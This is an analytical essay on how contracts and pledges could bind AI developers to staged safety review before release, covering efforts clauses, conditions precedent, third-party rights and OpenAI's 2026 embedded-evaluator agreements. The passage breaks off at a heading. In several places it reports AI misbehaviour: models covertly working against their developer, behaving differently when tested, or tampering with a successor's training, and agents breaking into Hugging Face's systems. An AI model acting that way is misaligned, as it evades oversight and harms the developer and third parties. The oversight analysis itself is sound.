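# Contracts that bind AI developers to staged safety review before release

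## What makes a promise of safety review legally binding?

An AI developer can promise in a contract to put a new model through a staged review, a fixed series of safety checks, each of which must be complete before the developer takes the next step towards release. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer. A contract about release does not cover internal deployment, which is use by the developer's own staff, unless the parties write otherwise. Few court decisions concern AI models, so most of the relevant law comes from company takeovers, loans, building work and government purchasing.

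Suppose a developer wants to release a model on Monday. On Friday, the cloud company that will host it points out that three of the forty tests they agreed on are unfinished. The developer thinks those three hardly matter. The cloud company's options depend mostly on what they wrote down months earlier, and first on whether they made a contract.

### From a promise to a contract

Two of the four things English and American courts look for are agreement, meaning that both sides accepted the same terms, and consideration, meaning something given in exchange. A cloud company that reserves computing capacity in return for a developer's promise of review has given consideration. If the developer later sends a letter volunteering ten more tests and asks for nothing back, that promise may be unenforceable for lack of consideration. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration if the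 other side reasonably relied on it, and English law enforces one made in a formal deed. French and German law do not require consideration.

The parties must also have intended to create legal relations. Lord Clarke gave the usual English test in *RTS Flexible Systems Ltd v Molkerei Alois Muller GmbH and Company KG*, a 2010 UK Supreme Court case between a maker of packaging machines and a dairy company. A judge looks at what the parties communicated by words and conduct and ignores what either privately had in mind. The two companies had changed their terms in August, and nobody suggested that they had no contract until November, after they had fallen out. A developer that submits its models for testing month after month, while the partner hosts them on the agreed terms, could likewise have a contract even though nobody signed the final draft. Whether a memorandum of understanding (a written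 record of what parties intend) binds them depends on its wording.

Last, the terms must be certain enough for a court to apply. A judge would struggle to apply "adequate safety testing" but could apply a list of forty named tests with a passing score for each. Lord Clarke accepted that parties can leave even economically important terms open and still have a contract, if their behaviour shows that they did not mean to wait for those terms. A contract that omits the price of repeat tests would therefore probably still be binding. But if it does not define when a test counts as finished, the review promise could be too uncertain to enforce, even though the rest of the hosting deal stands.

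### One sentence at four strengths

With a contract in place, the wording decides how much the cloud company got. The parties could have written any of these:

- *An aim:* "The developer intends to finish the agreed tests before release."
- *An efforts duty:* "The developer will use commercially reasonable efforts to finish the agreed tests before release."
- *A flat promise, or covenant:* "The developer will not release the model until it has finished the agreed tests."
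- *A condition precedent:* "The cloud company has no duty to host the model unless and until the evaluator has signed the certificate in Annex A."

A stated aim to complete a safety review before release gives the other party almost no legal protection. If the developer honestly held that intention when it signed the contract and later changed its mind, it has broken no promise.

Duties to make an effort are harder to classify, and the best recent guide to them is Johnson & Johnson's (J&J's) 2019 purchase of the surgical robotics company Auris. J&J paid $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached regulatory and sales targets. It promised "commercially reasonable efforts" towards the regulatory targets, which the contract defined as the effort it usually gave its own priority devices. In deciding how much effort to make, J&J could consider ten listed factors,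 including safety and profitability. J&J then tested Auris's main robot against an in-house rival in a 25-day contest, for which more than 80 Auris staff stopped their development work. It later combined the two programmes, although its own documents predicted delay, and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

J&J argued that the ten factors left it free to make business judgements of this kind. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in January 2026 in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Justice LeGrow (2026) held that the factors let J&J choose among reasonable routes to the targets, but not take steps that predictably undermined them. The $2.25 billion J&J had spent on the programme did not help its case, since much of the money had gone to other projects. J&J also missed a deadline for a different Auris device after failing to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration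 (FDA) that no new clinical trial was necessary. Those efforts still counted as commercially reasonable because J&J had been trying to reach the target.

A developer under a similar clause could therefore pick a test method that turns out to be slow, but it could not move its testers to another product a month before launch and then defend itself by citing the size of its overall safety budget. The developer's duty depends heavily on which standard applies. LeGrow distinguishes an inward-facing standard, which measures a company against its own practice, from an outward-facing one, which measures it against similar companies. An outward-facing standard requires less of the developer once rivals start cutting their tests short, even though it otherwise looks the more demanding of the two.

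It is arguable whether the efforts clause obliges the developer to postpone Monday's launch. The cloud company would say that releasing now defeats the goal. The developer would answer that it tried properly, ran out of time, and never promised to give up a launch date.

If a developer flatly promises to complete 40 safety tests before release, releasing the model after only 37 is a breach, however hard the developer tried. The cloud company that hosts the model can sue, but it may still have to go on hosting it. New York Appellate Digest (2013) quotes the New York rule that a party must perform an express condition literally, but where the parties used only the language of promise, substantial compliance is enough that the other side must still perform its duties. Completing 37 of the 40 tests might count as substantial compliance, but that would be much harder to argue if the missing three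 tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

A condition precedent, an event that must happen before a contractual right or duty arises, is enforced strictly. In *MHR Capital Partners LP v Presstek, Inc*, Judge Graffeo (2009) treated "if", "unless" and "until" as unmistakable signs of one. Presstek had agreed to buy a struggling printing supplier, and a neutral holder was to keep the signed papers "unless and until" the supplier's bank executed a consent form by 22 June 2004. That day the bank sent a letter that consented to the sale but left out some of what the form required, including a commitment to keep funding the supplier. Presstek withdrew, and creditors who had expected to be paid from the deal sued for $14 million and lost. By the same logic, an evaluator's email reporting no serious problems so far would not substitute for the signed certificate in Annex A.

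A party cannot rely on the failure of a condition that it blocked. If the cloud company denied the evaluator the machines for the last three tests, it could not then point to the missing certificate. Proving this kind of obstruction takes more than suspicion. Presstek made a more lucrative deal for the same business a month later, and Graffeo held that this alone did not raise a factual question about whether Presstek had obstructed the bank. A cloud company that launched a competing model soon after refusing to host this one would look bad, but it would have the same defense.

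Strictness also causes trouble when circumstances change. Each of Auris's regulatory payments depended on "510(k)" clearance, an FDA route for devices that resemble ones already on the market. After the sale, the FDA closed that route for the main robot's first approval and required another. The trial court treated the new route as equivalent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on that point and took away the damages for a $400 million milestone, because the parties could have added "or any successor or alternative pathway" but had not. A release condition that names one version of a test suite could fail in the same way, since the evaluator may retire that version before the model is ready.

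A condition governs only what the contract provides, so a developer with its own data centres can leave the cloud company's condition unmet and release the model from its own machines without breaking any promise. A cautious partner would therefore ask for both a flat promise not to release the model anywhere before review and a condition on the partner's own duty to host.

### Who can change the promise, and who can enforce it

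A developer could make the same promise to finish the tests in its own safety framework, its policy on which tests it runs and when it would hold a model back. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, ranks such voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design in its sample. Companies can revise them without anyone else's agreement, and when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

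Making a pledge public does not give anyone the right to sue over it. In 2023 fifteen companies gave the White House commitments that included making products safe before public release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same ground. The text sounds firmer in places. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies "will treat" the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) as core intellectual property. But the word "will" does not create a contract where nobody gave anything in exchange or intended the promise to be legally binding.

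Pledges can also have some legal effect through consumer protection law. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's commentary published within days of the first announcement, argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them. The commission acts against companies that deceive consumers, so it would look at whether a company's conduct matched what it told the public. A company can avoid a mismatch by testing more, or by openly withdrawing the pledge before it acts.

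A statute binds a developer whether or not the developer agreed to it. Only the legislature can change it, and a regulator or prosecutor can usually enforce it. Presidential orders are less durable because a president can revoke them without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that had set federal AI safety requirements, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

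A contract binds a developer more firmly than a framework does because the developer needs the other party's consent to change it. No one else has to agree, however, so the developer and the cloud company can amend or waive the review quickly and in private. A cloud company that expects to earn money from the launch may be glad to do so.

### The other party and what it can withhold

The choice of counterparty therefore matters about as much as the contract's wording. The table lists the likely counterparties, what each could withhold without first going to court if its contract allows, and why withholding it might have little effect.

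| Counterparty | What it can withhold | Limits on its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier | Computing capacity to train or run the model | It earns from the release, and the developer may have a second supplier |
| Distributor | Access to its customers, app store or sales staff | The developer can sell directly |
| Investor | The next instalment of money, or a consent that its shares entitle it to give | Delay can lower the value of its own stake |
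| Customer | Orders, payment and acceptance of the product | Few customers are big enough to hold up a general release |
| Evaluator | A signed report or certificate, and the use of its name | It often relies on the developer for access and fees |
| Government, as buyer or testing partner | Purchases, specialist testers and classified knowledge | Its priorities can change with an election |
| Rival developer | Its own matching promise to wait | Competition law restricts agreements between rivals |

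### Why the public usually cannot sue

The table includes no members of the public, although the public bears most of the risk if a dangerous model gets out. Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, with some exceptions. If the developer and the cloud company both let the review lapse, a person who read about their agreement in a newspaper has no claim under it.

The main American exception lets intended beneficiaries enforce a contract. *CACI No. 301. Third-Party Beneficiary*, a standard California jury instruction on Justia, reproduces the widely used Restatement test. An outsider can qualify if a right to performance would fit what both parties intended and the circumstances indicate that the party receiving the promise meant the outsider to benefit. Anyone else who gains from the contract is an incidental beneficiary and cannot enforce it.

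Members of the public probably can't enforce a safety agreement that a government makes on their behalf. In a similar case, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had contracted with the US government to train and employ residents of a poor part of Los Angeles, and residents sued when the jobs failed to appear. The California Supreme Court ruled against the residents because nothing in the contracts made the companies liable to them. It treated them as only incidental beneficiaries, since the jobs and training were a means of carrying out public purposes, not gifts to the residents. The general population, which a model-testing agreement protects, has an even weaker case than people whom a jobs programme was meant to employ. RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a college textbook chapter, gives the general rule that members of the public are only incidental beneficiaries of government contracts.

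The contract could give members of the public the right to enforce the review. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly provides for it, and *Contract in Favour of a Third Party* (Max-EuP 2012) traces similar devices in French, German and Scots law. A developer is unlikely to accept millions of possible claimants, but it might accept one, such as a named charity. As RVCC explains, unless the contract requires the beneficiary's consent, the parties can generally cancel the benefit until the beneficiary has sued, relied on it, or agreed to it at a party's request. People injured by a model may have claims for negligence or a defective product, but normally only after the harm has occurred.

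### What the partner can ask for

That leaves the cloud company, on Friday, with whatever its contract allows:

- Damages are money meant to put it where it would have been had the developer kept its promise.
- Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fixed in advance for a stated breach, which spares the cloud company from having to prove its loss.
- An injunction is a court order, here one forbidding the release, and a judge can refuse it.
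- Specific performance is an order to carry out the promise itself, for instance by finishing the three tests.
- Termination ends the contract after a sufficiently serious breach, along with the cloud company's duty to keep hosting.
- Withholding performance means declining to host the model while a condition remains unmet, and the cloud company can do it on Friday evening without asking a judge.

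## What do current testing agreements and pledges oblige developers to do?

Governments and independent evaluators test many of the most capable AI models, often before release. Their announced arrangements with developers give them access to the models, and sometimes a right to publish, but none is known to let a tester hold back a release. A developer can generally launch a model within days of handing it over, whatever the tester has found by then.

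The arrangements differ in whether they are binding, whether they require access before release, whether they make the developer delay release, who may publish the results, and what happens if the developer breaks its commitments.

### Government testing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced that the institute would receive access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, and would suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

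News reports described the memoranda as non-binding. If so, the promise of access is only a stated aim. Even if a court treated the memoranda as contracts, it would find little in NIST's description that could delay a release. Access before release could mean three months or three days. NIST named no score that a model must reach, and it did not say that a company must act on the institute's suggestions. A company could give the institute a finished model for a few days, receive an alarming report and release the model the same day.

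The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by arrangement with developers, and no British statute requires developers to give it access. Still, both governments have had early access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had worked with both institutes and several private evaluators. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors early versions as well as the version it planned to release. Early versions give testers more time, but the results may not hold for the released model.

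OpenAI also said that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside a model. This leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. The institutes sometimes publish their own findings. In December 2024 they issued a joint report on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1, but the model had launched about two weeks earlier, so people could use it before they could read the results.

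If a company stopped sharing its models, neither institute would have much legal basis to sue. Each could complain publicly, and the government could withdraw the help of staff with classified knowledge of weapons. Developers have few other places to ask whether their models would help someone build a weapon, so they have a reason to keep cooperating without a contract. That reason is weaker in the last week before a launch, when a developer already has most of the advice it wanted and the remaining tests can only delay the release.

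### The White House Accord

The White House has twice collected safety pledges from AI companies. The fifteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised internal and external testing, but each could choose its external testers, the tests and the time allowed for testing.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

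Each of the three elements would do something, but none amounts to a staged review:

- **Internal controls** are the company's own procedures. A company that promises to have controls has not yet said what they will require before a release.
- **An external auditor** can check whether the company follows those procedures. If they allow a launch with three tests unfinished, a launch with three tests unfinished could pass the audit.
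- **A board committee** could stop a launch, but a company's board could do that before the accord too.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Without a statute, that person could ask questions and criticise a company publicly but could not order it to delay a release. The most plausible legal consequence of ignoring the accord is a consumer protection case, as with the 2023 commitments. An auditor's report would make it easier to prove that a company had broken its promises.

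OpenAI has treated the accord as a reason to give evaluators access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a fairly modest commitment, and OpenAI's chief executive had promised something larger two weeks before he signed it.

### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

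On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records or staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". The heads of several other AI companies backed the idea.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, bases its case for embedded evaluators on three problems with testing just before launch (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, for instance if a model tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot inspect those. Models may also behave differently when they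 detect a test. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

This argument is a problem for anyone who relies on a release clause alone. The cloud company's promise of forty tests before release doesn't address harm that a model causes during internal use in March if the developer plans to launch it in June. An embedded evaluator could notice the harm in March if the evaluator's own agreement covers internal use.

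The September pledges did not themselves create such an agreement. Nobody gave Altman anything in exchange for his promise, and a judge would have trouble applying the term "employee-like", since a new sales recruit and the head of research are both employees. It is also unclear who would sue. An evaluator that hired staff and turned down other work because of the pledge might argue that it had reasonably relied on it, but the claim would be weak because the post names no evaluator, start date or set of records.

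Within days, several groups tried to fill in the details. More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for access equivalent to that of a developer's "highly privileged employees". This is a better test than "employee-like" because it refers to the senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. A court or an arbitrator could compare the evaluators' access with what those staff can open.

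*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, called for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. It said assessors should cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment).

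OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and try to prove them right or wrong. It warned that the exercise "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

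### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.
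- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Testing agreements are much closer to contracts than the September pledges. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives OpenAI the right to see the report early and bars Transluce from publishing certain results. The agreement can still have consideration even though Transluce takes no payment, because OpenAI provides access, computing and equipment, and Transluce provides its work and accepts limits on what it can publish.

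Other parts of the arrangements are still plans. Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details to follow. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, says that a second METR assessment, on monitoring, is "pending mutual agreement on the assessment scope". If OpenAI dropped either plan, the evaluator would probably have no claim, because the parties have not settled what OpenAI would have to provide.

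Even within the agreed parts, the duties that a court could most easily enforce seem to fall on the evaluators. If a Transluce researcher published test results for a model that OpenAI uses only internally, OpenAI could point to a clear prohibition and describe the commercial harm. But OpenAI could refuse a request from Transluce to see five more models without breaching the agreement, which lets OpenAI decide on requests for more access. Withholding records that OpenAI had definitely promised would be a breach, but a nonprofit that charges no fee would struggle to show a financial loss.

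Transluce can also respond to refusals through its public report, which will state what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Because Transluce depends on its reputation for independence, this is probably worth more to it than a claim for damages. It also puts some pressure on OpenAI, since a published list of refusals would be embarrassing, but that pressure comes when the report is published, after the six weeks are over.

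### How a finding gets from OpenAI to the public

Apollo has the most elaborate terms. Suppose, for example, that an OpenAI engineer learns that the company's monitoring of one internal model failed for a week. The engineer thinks Apollo ought to know.

The first obstacle is the list of approved contacts. Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has selected and can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If someone outside the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer therefore cannot raise the problem with Apollo in confidence unless already on the list.

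Apollo has access to OpenAI's code, training data, records of some training runs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If Apollo wanted monitoring records from a week when something went wrong, and that week fell outside the agreed period, OpenAI would not have to hand anything over. Follow-up questions about confidential information also have to go through OpenAI.

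If the week falls inside the period, OpenAI can still withhold records on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That limit gives Apollo a term to cite if OpenAI hides something embarrassing, but a breach would be hard to prove. Monitoring records at an AI company will often contain details of how it builds its models, so OpenAI could have a genuine intellectual property reason to withhold records that are also embarrassing. A tighter clause would require OpenAI to show the disputed record to a neutral person, who could decide whether the stated ground was real.

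Apollo now has the engineer's account but may have no documents. It cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it, in effect stating that the company stands behind it, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A rule like this makes some sense because an engineer can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published report would spread the mistake widely. But readers learn very little from a refusal. If Apollo writes that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring, the statement could be false, true and damaging, or something that nobody at OpenAI had time to check.

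Apollo will publish two reports: one on whether training rewards subversion, and one on evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Each will give methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss its own limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

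So Apollo could probably tell the public that it had found a serious weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, but it might have to leave out the records that would let anyone else check the claim. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of OpenAI's nonprofit board and can halt a release.

Transluce's redaction clause looks broader than Apollo's. It covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an outsider sees inside an AI company. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest of its report and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it can take the matter from its contact at the company to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, but nobody outside OpenAI's own structure decides the dispute.

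The November terms are still an improvement on those OpenAI gave evaluators a few months earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The November terms at least allow Apollo and Transluce to tell readers that something important is missing.

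### What the evaluators asked for and what they got

The AI Evaluator Forum called its conditions a minimum. The November terms meet some of them and fall well short of others.

| The forum's condition | What the November agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and no payment depends on their findings | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for its computing and lends equipment and workspace |
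| Several evaluators bring different kinds of expertise | Four organisations have separate tasks |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, with narrow and time-limited redaction | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators can speak to the developer's board without a filter | Transluce can raise concerns directly with the SSC, which receives its full findings |
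| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's published list of terms contains no such protection |
| Access matches that of highly privileged staff, with direct private conversations | Apollo and Transluce see selected models and records. Apollo speaks to approved contacts |

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to fit into the table. Mowshowitz says its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it has promised to publish some of what it learns. But its main readers are OpenAI's own engineers, so its job is different from an auditor's, and a partner who wanted an independent check before release should not count Goodfire's involvement as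 one.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the forum's letter in September in a personal capacity. In November his organisation accepted terms that do not meet several of the letter's conditions. This shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when only the developer can grant access. Transluce could have refused, but OpenAI might then have found a less careful evaluator, or none. Transluce agreed to a limited pilot and published the limits.

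The length of the visits also matters. GovAI wanted continuous assessment, while Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. An evaluator with a fixed end date can find existing problems but can't check whether OpenAI keeps a fix in place after the visit. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident, their researchers had six days on site in total and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses that experience to question how thorough such assessments can be.

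### Did OpenAI deliver "employee-like" access?

Many AI safety researchers said within a day or two that it had not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, which is hard when the company picks the staff.

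METR's agreement with OpenAI gives the critics a second example. In October, METR had published a proposal for assessing alignment in which outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The proposal envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of the November agreement was "less expansive". The agreement covers one training run. That run is OpenAI's largest, and METR can set its own priorities within it, so the assessment could still find something important. But METR cannot investigate a suspected problem in other parts of the company, as an employee might.

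Three former OpenAI safety researchers also objected. Mowshowitz reports that they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and that OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make the approved contacts more cautious, so that engineers give Apollo short answers even when they have permission to talk.

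OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they can use a set process to get an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

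OpenAI is right that nobody had settled the standards, and the AI Evaluator Forum itself said that its list was incomplete. OpenAI also has a real security problem, because evaluators may work with several developers and, according to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. That risk would justify company devices, background checks and limits on what leaves the building. It is a weaker reason to require an evaluator who is already inside and bound to confidentiality to tell OpenAI before speaking to an engineer.

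The critics have the better case on the narrower question of whether OpenAI kept its September promise. Transluce, one of OpenAI's own evaluators, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI explains why access is limited for now but doesn't show that the limits match what Altman said. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord's promise of independent assessments is much easier to satisfy, and the November agreements plausibly satisfy it.

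None of this gives anyone a good legal claim. Altman's pledge could become more useful if an evaluator wrote it into its next agreement. Transluce's 2027 assessment is an obvious opportunity, since the parties still have to negotiate the details. A clause could promise the evaluator the same access as a named senior role at OpenAI, with listed exceptions. The parties could then compare two sets of permissions instead of arguing about what "employee-like" means.

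### Can an evaluator delay a release?

Neither Apollo nor Transluce has announced a power to delay a release, and the reported terms for METR and Goodfire contain none. An unpublished clause may grant such a power, since Transluce does not claim to list every term. But this seems unlikely, because a right to hold back an OpenAI model would be the most important concession any evaluator had ever obtained, and these evaluators have been quite open about much smaller ones.

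The agreements provide access before release. Apollo will see selected unreleased models, and Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But nothing published ties a launch date to the end of an assessment, either through a flat promise to wait or through a condition that an evaluator must satisfy, the two kinds of term in the cloud company's example. OpenAI could release a model in Apollo's second month, while the evaluators were still examining how it had trained that model, without breaking any known promise.

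The publication rules also make a public warning before launch unlikely. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only models that people can already use. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model in January, it could tell OpenAI and the SSC but not the public. Once OpenAI released the model in February, Transluce could argue that the ban had lapsed because the model was no longer internal-only. OpenAI could answer that Transluce had obtained the results while the ban applied. The published wording does not clearly settle whether Transluce could then publish those results, though a sentence in the agreement could settle it.

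The waiting period in OpenAI's September principles also applies to the evaluator. OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it, for the good safety reason that an early report could show attackers how to exploit the weakness. By the same reasoning, if a flaw is dangerous enough to keep out of a public report until OpenAI has repaired it, there is a fair case for withholding the affected model from the public until then.

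For now, an evaluator that wants to stop a launch has to persuade someone else to do it. The obvious choice is the SSC, which will have the unredacted findings and the authority to act on them. Transluce's planned assessment in 2027 may also show how much its work influences releases, since OpenAI has said it will share information on how test results inform its release decisions. Transluce could then study those decisions but would still have no part in making them. To give Transluce a part, OpenAI would have to add a promise not to release a model under assessment until the SSC has received the evaluator's report and recorded a decision on it.

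## What happened when companies agreed to review releases jointly?

Two pairs of AI companies have tried a stronger measure than outside evaluation, a joint board with a say over powerful models. Google reportedly agreed to one when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft and OpenAI set one up in 2021. Neither pair has published its agreement, so outsiders know about the boards only from company statements, sworn testimony and press reports. Several of the press reports rely on the same few people.

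### Google and DeepMind's ethics board

Everything public about the DeepMind agreement comes from journalists. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement as part of Google's acquisition of DeepMind. Under the reported agreement, an Ethics Board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

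An agreement that requires joint review only for AGI leaves out many other systems. Google put DeepMind's speech-generating software into its voice assistant in 2017, and on the reported terms the Ethics Board had no role in that decision because the software was not AGI. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might also fall well short of AGI. DeepMind and Google could have complied with the agreement for years without jointly reviewing any products.

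Google's ownership of DeepMind was probably a bigger problem. DeepMind could refuse Google's money if it disliked the terms, but only before the sale. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so it can usually decide whether the subsidiary sues, and it can have both companies sign an amendment to the agreement. The founders could have guarded against this by signing in their own names or by giving an outside charity the right to enforce the agreement. It is not publicly known whether they did either.

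In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. One proposal was to use a legal structure designed for nonprofits, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reportedly told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work. Such a board could still stop a bad launch, but Google would control the decision.

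The failed bid suggests that the founders thought the 2014 agreement protected them too little, although they may also have wanted independence for other reasons. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group in 2023, so it might now be hard to work out which models the agreement covers. Nobody has reported a breach, perhaps because the trigger never occurred. DeepMind is therefore a poor test of whether companies follow a joint review when they have a launch date to meet. Microsoft and OpenAI are a better test because they had launch dates.

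### The Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

In a statement prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed review before its first release or "downstream deployment" (use in a later product). The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose processes they had established in 2021, conducted the reviews.

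Teams from the companies prepared detailed files for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The DSB's job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product. Microsoft said the companies had used the joint process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

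This comes close to a staged review, and its trigger has two advantages. It depends on what a model can do, so a company cannot avoid review by giving the model a modest name. The trigger also covers later uses of the same model, so OpenAI's launch would not automatically clear Microsoft to put the model into a search engine.

But Microsoft did not say whether the DSB was part of a contract, how it reached decisions, what happened if the two companies disagreed, or whether a launch had to wait for a decision. It described the partnership as resting on "a shared commitment to responsible development and deployment practices", which sounds more like an aim than a promise. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a thread about the terms on an AI safety forum, describes the details as "opaque". A judge might still find a binding agreement in years of consistent conduct, as the UK Supreme Court did in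 the packaging machines case, but someone would first have to show the judge what the rules were.

### The India test

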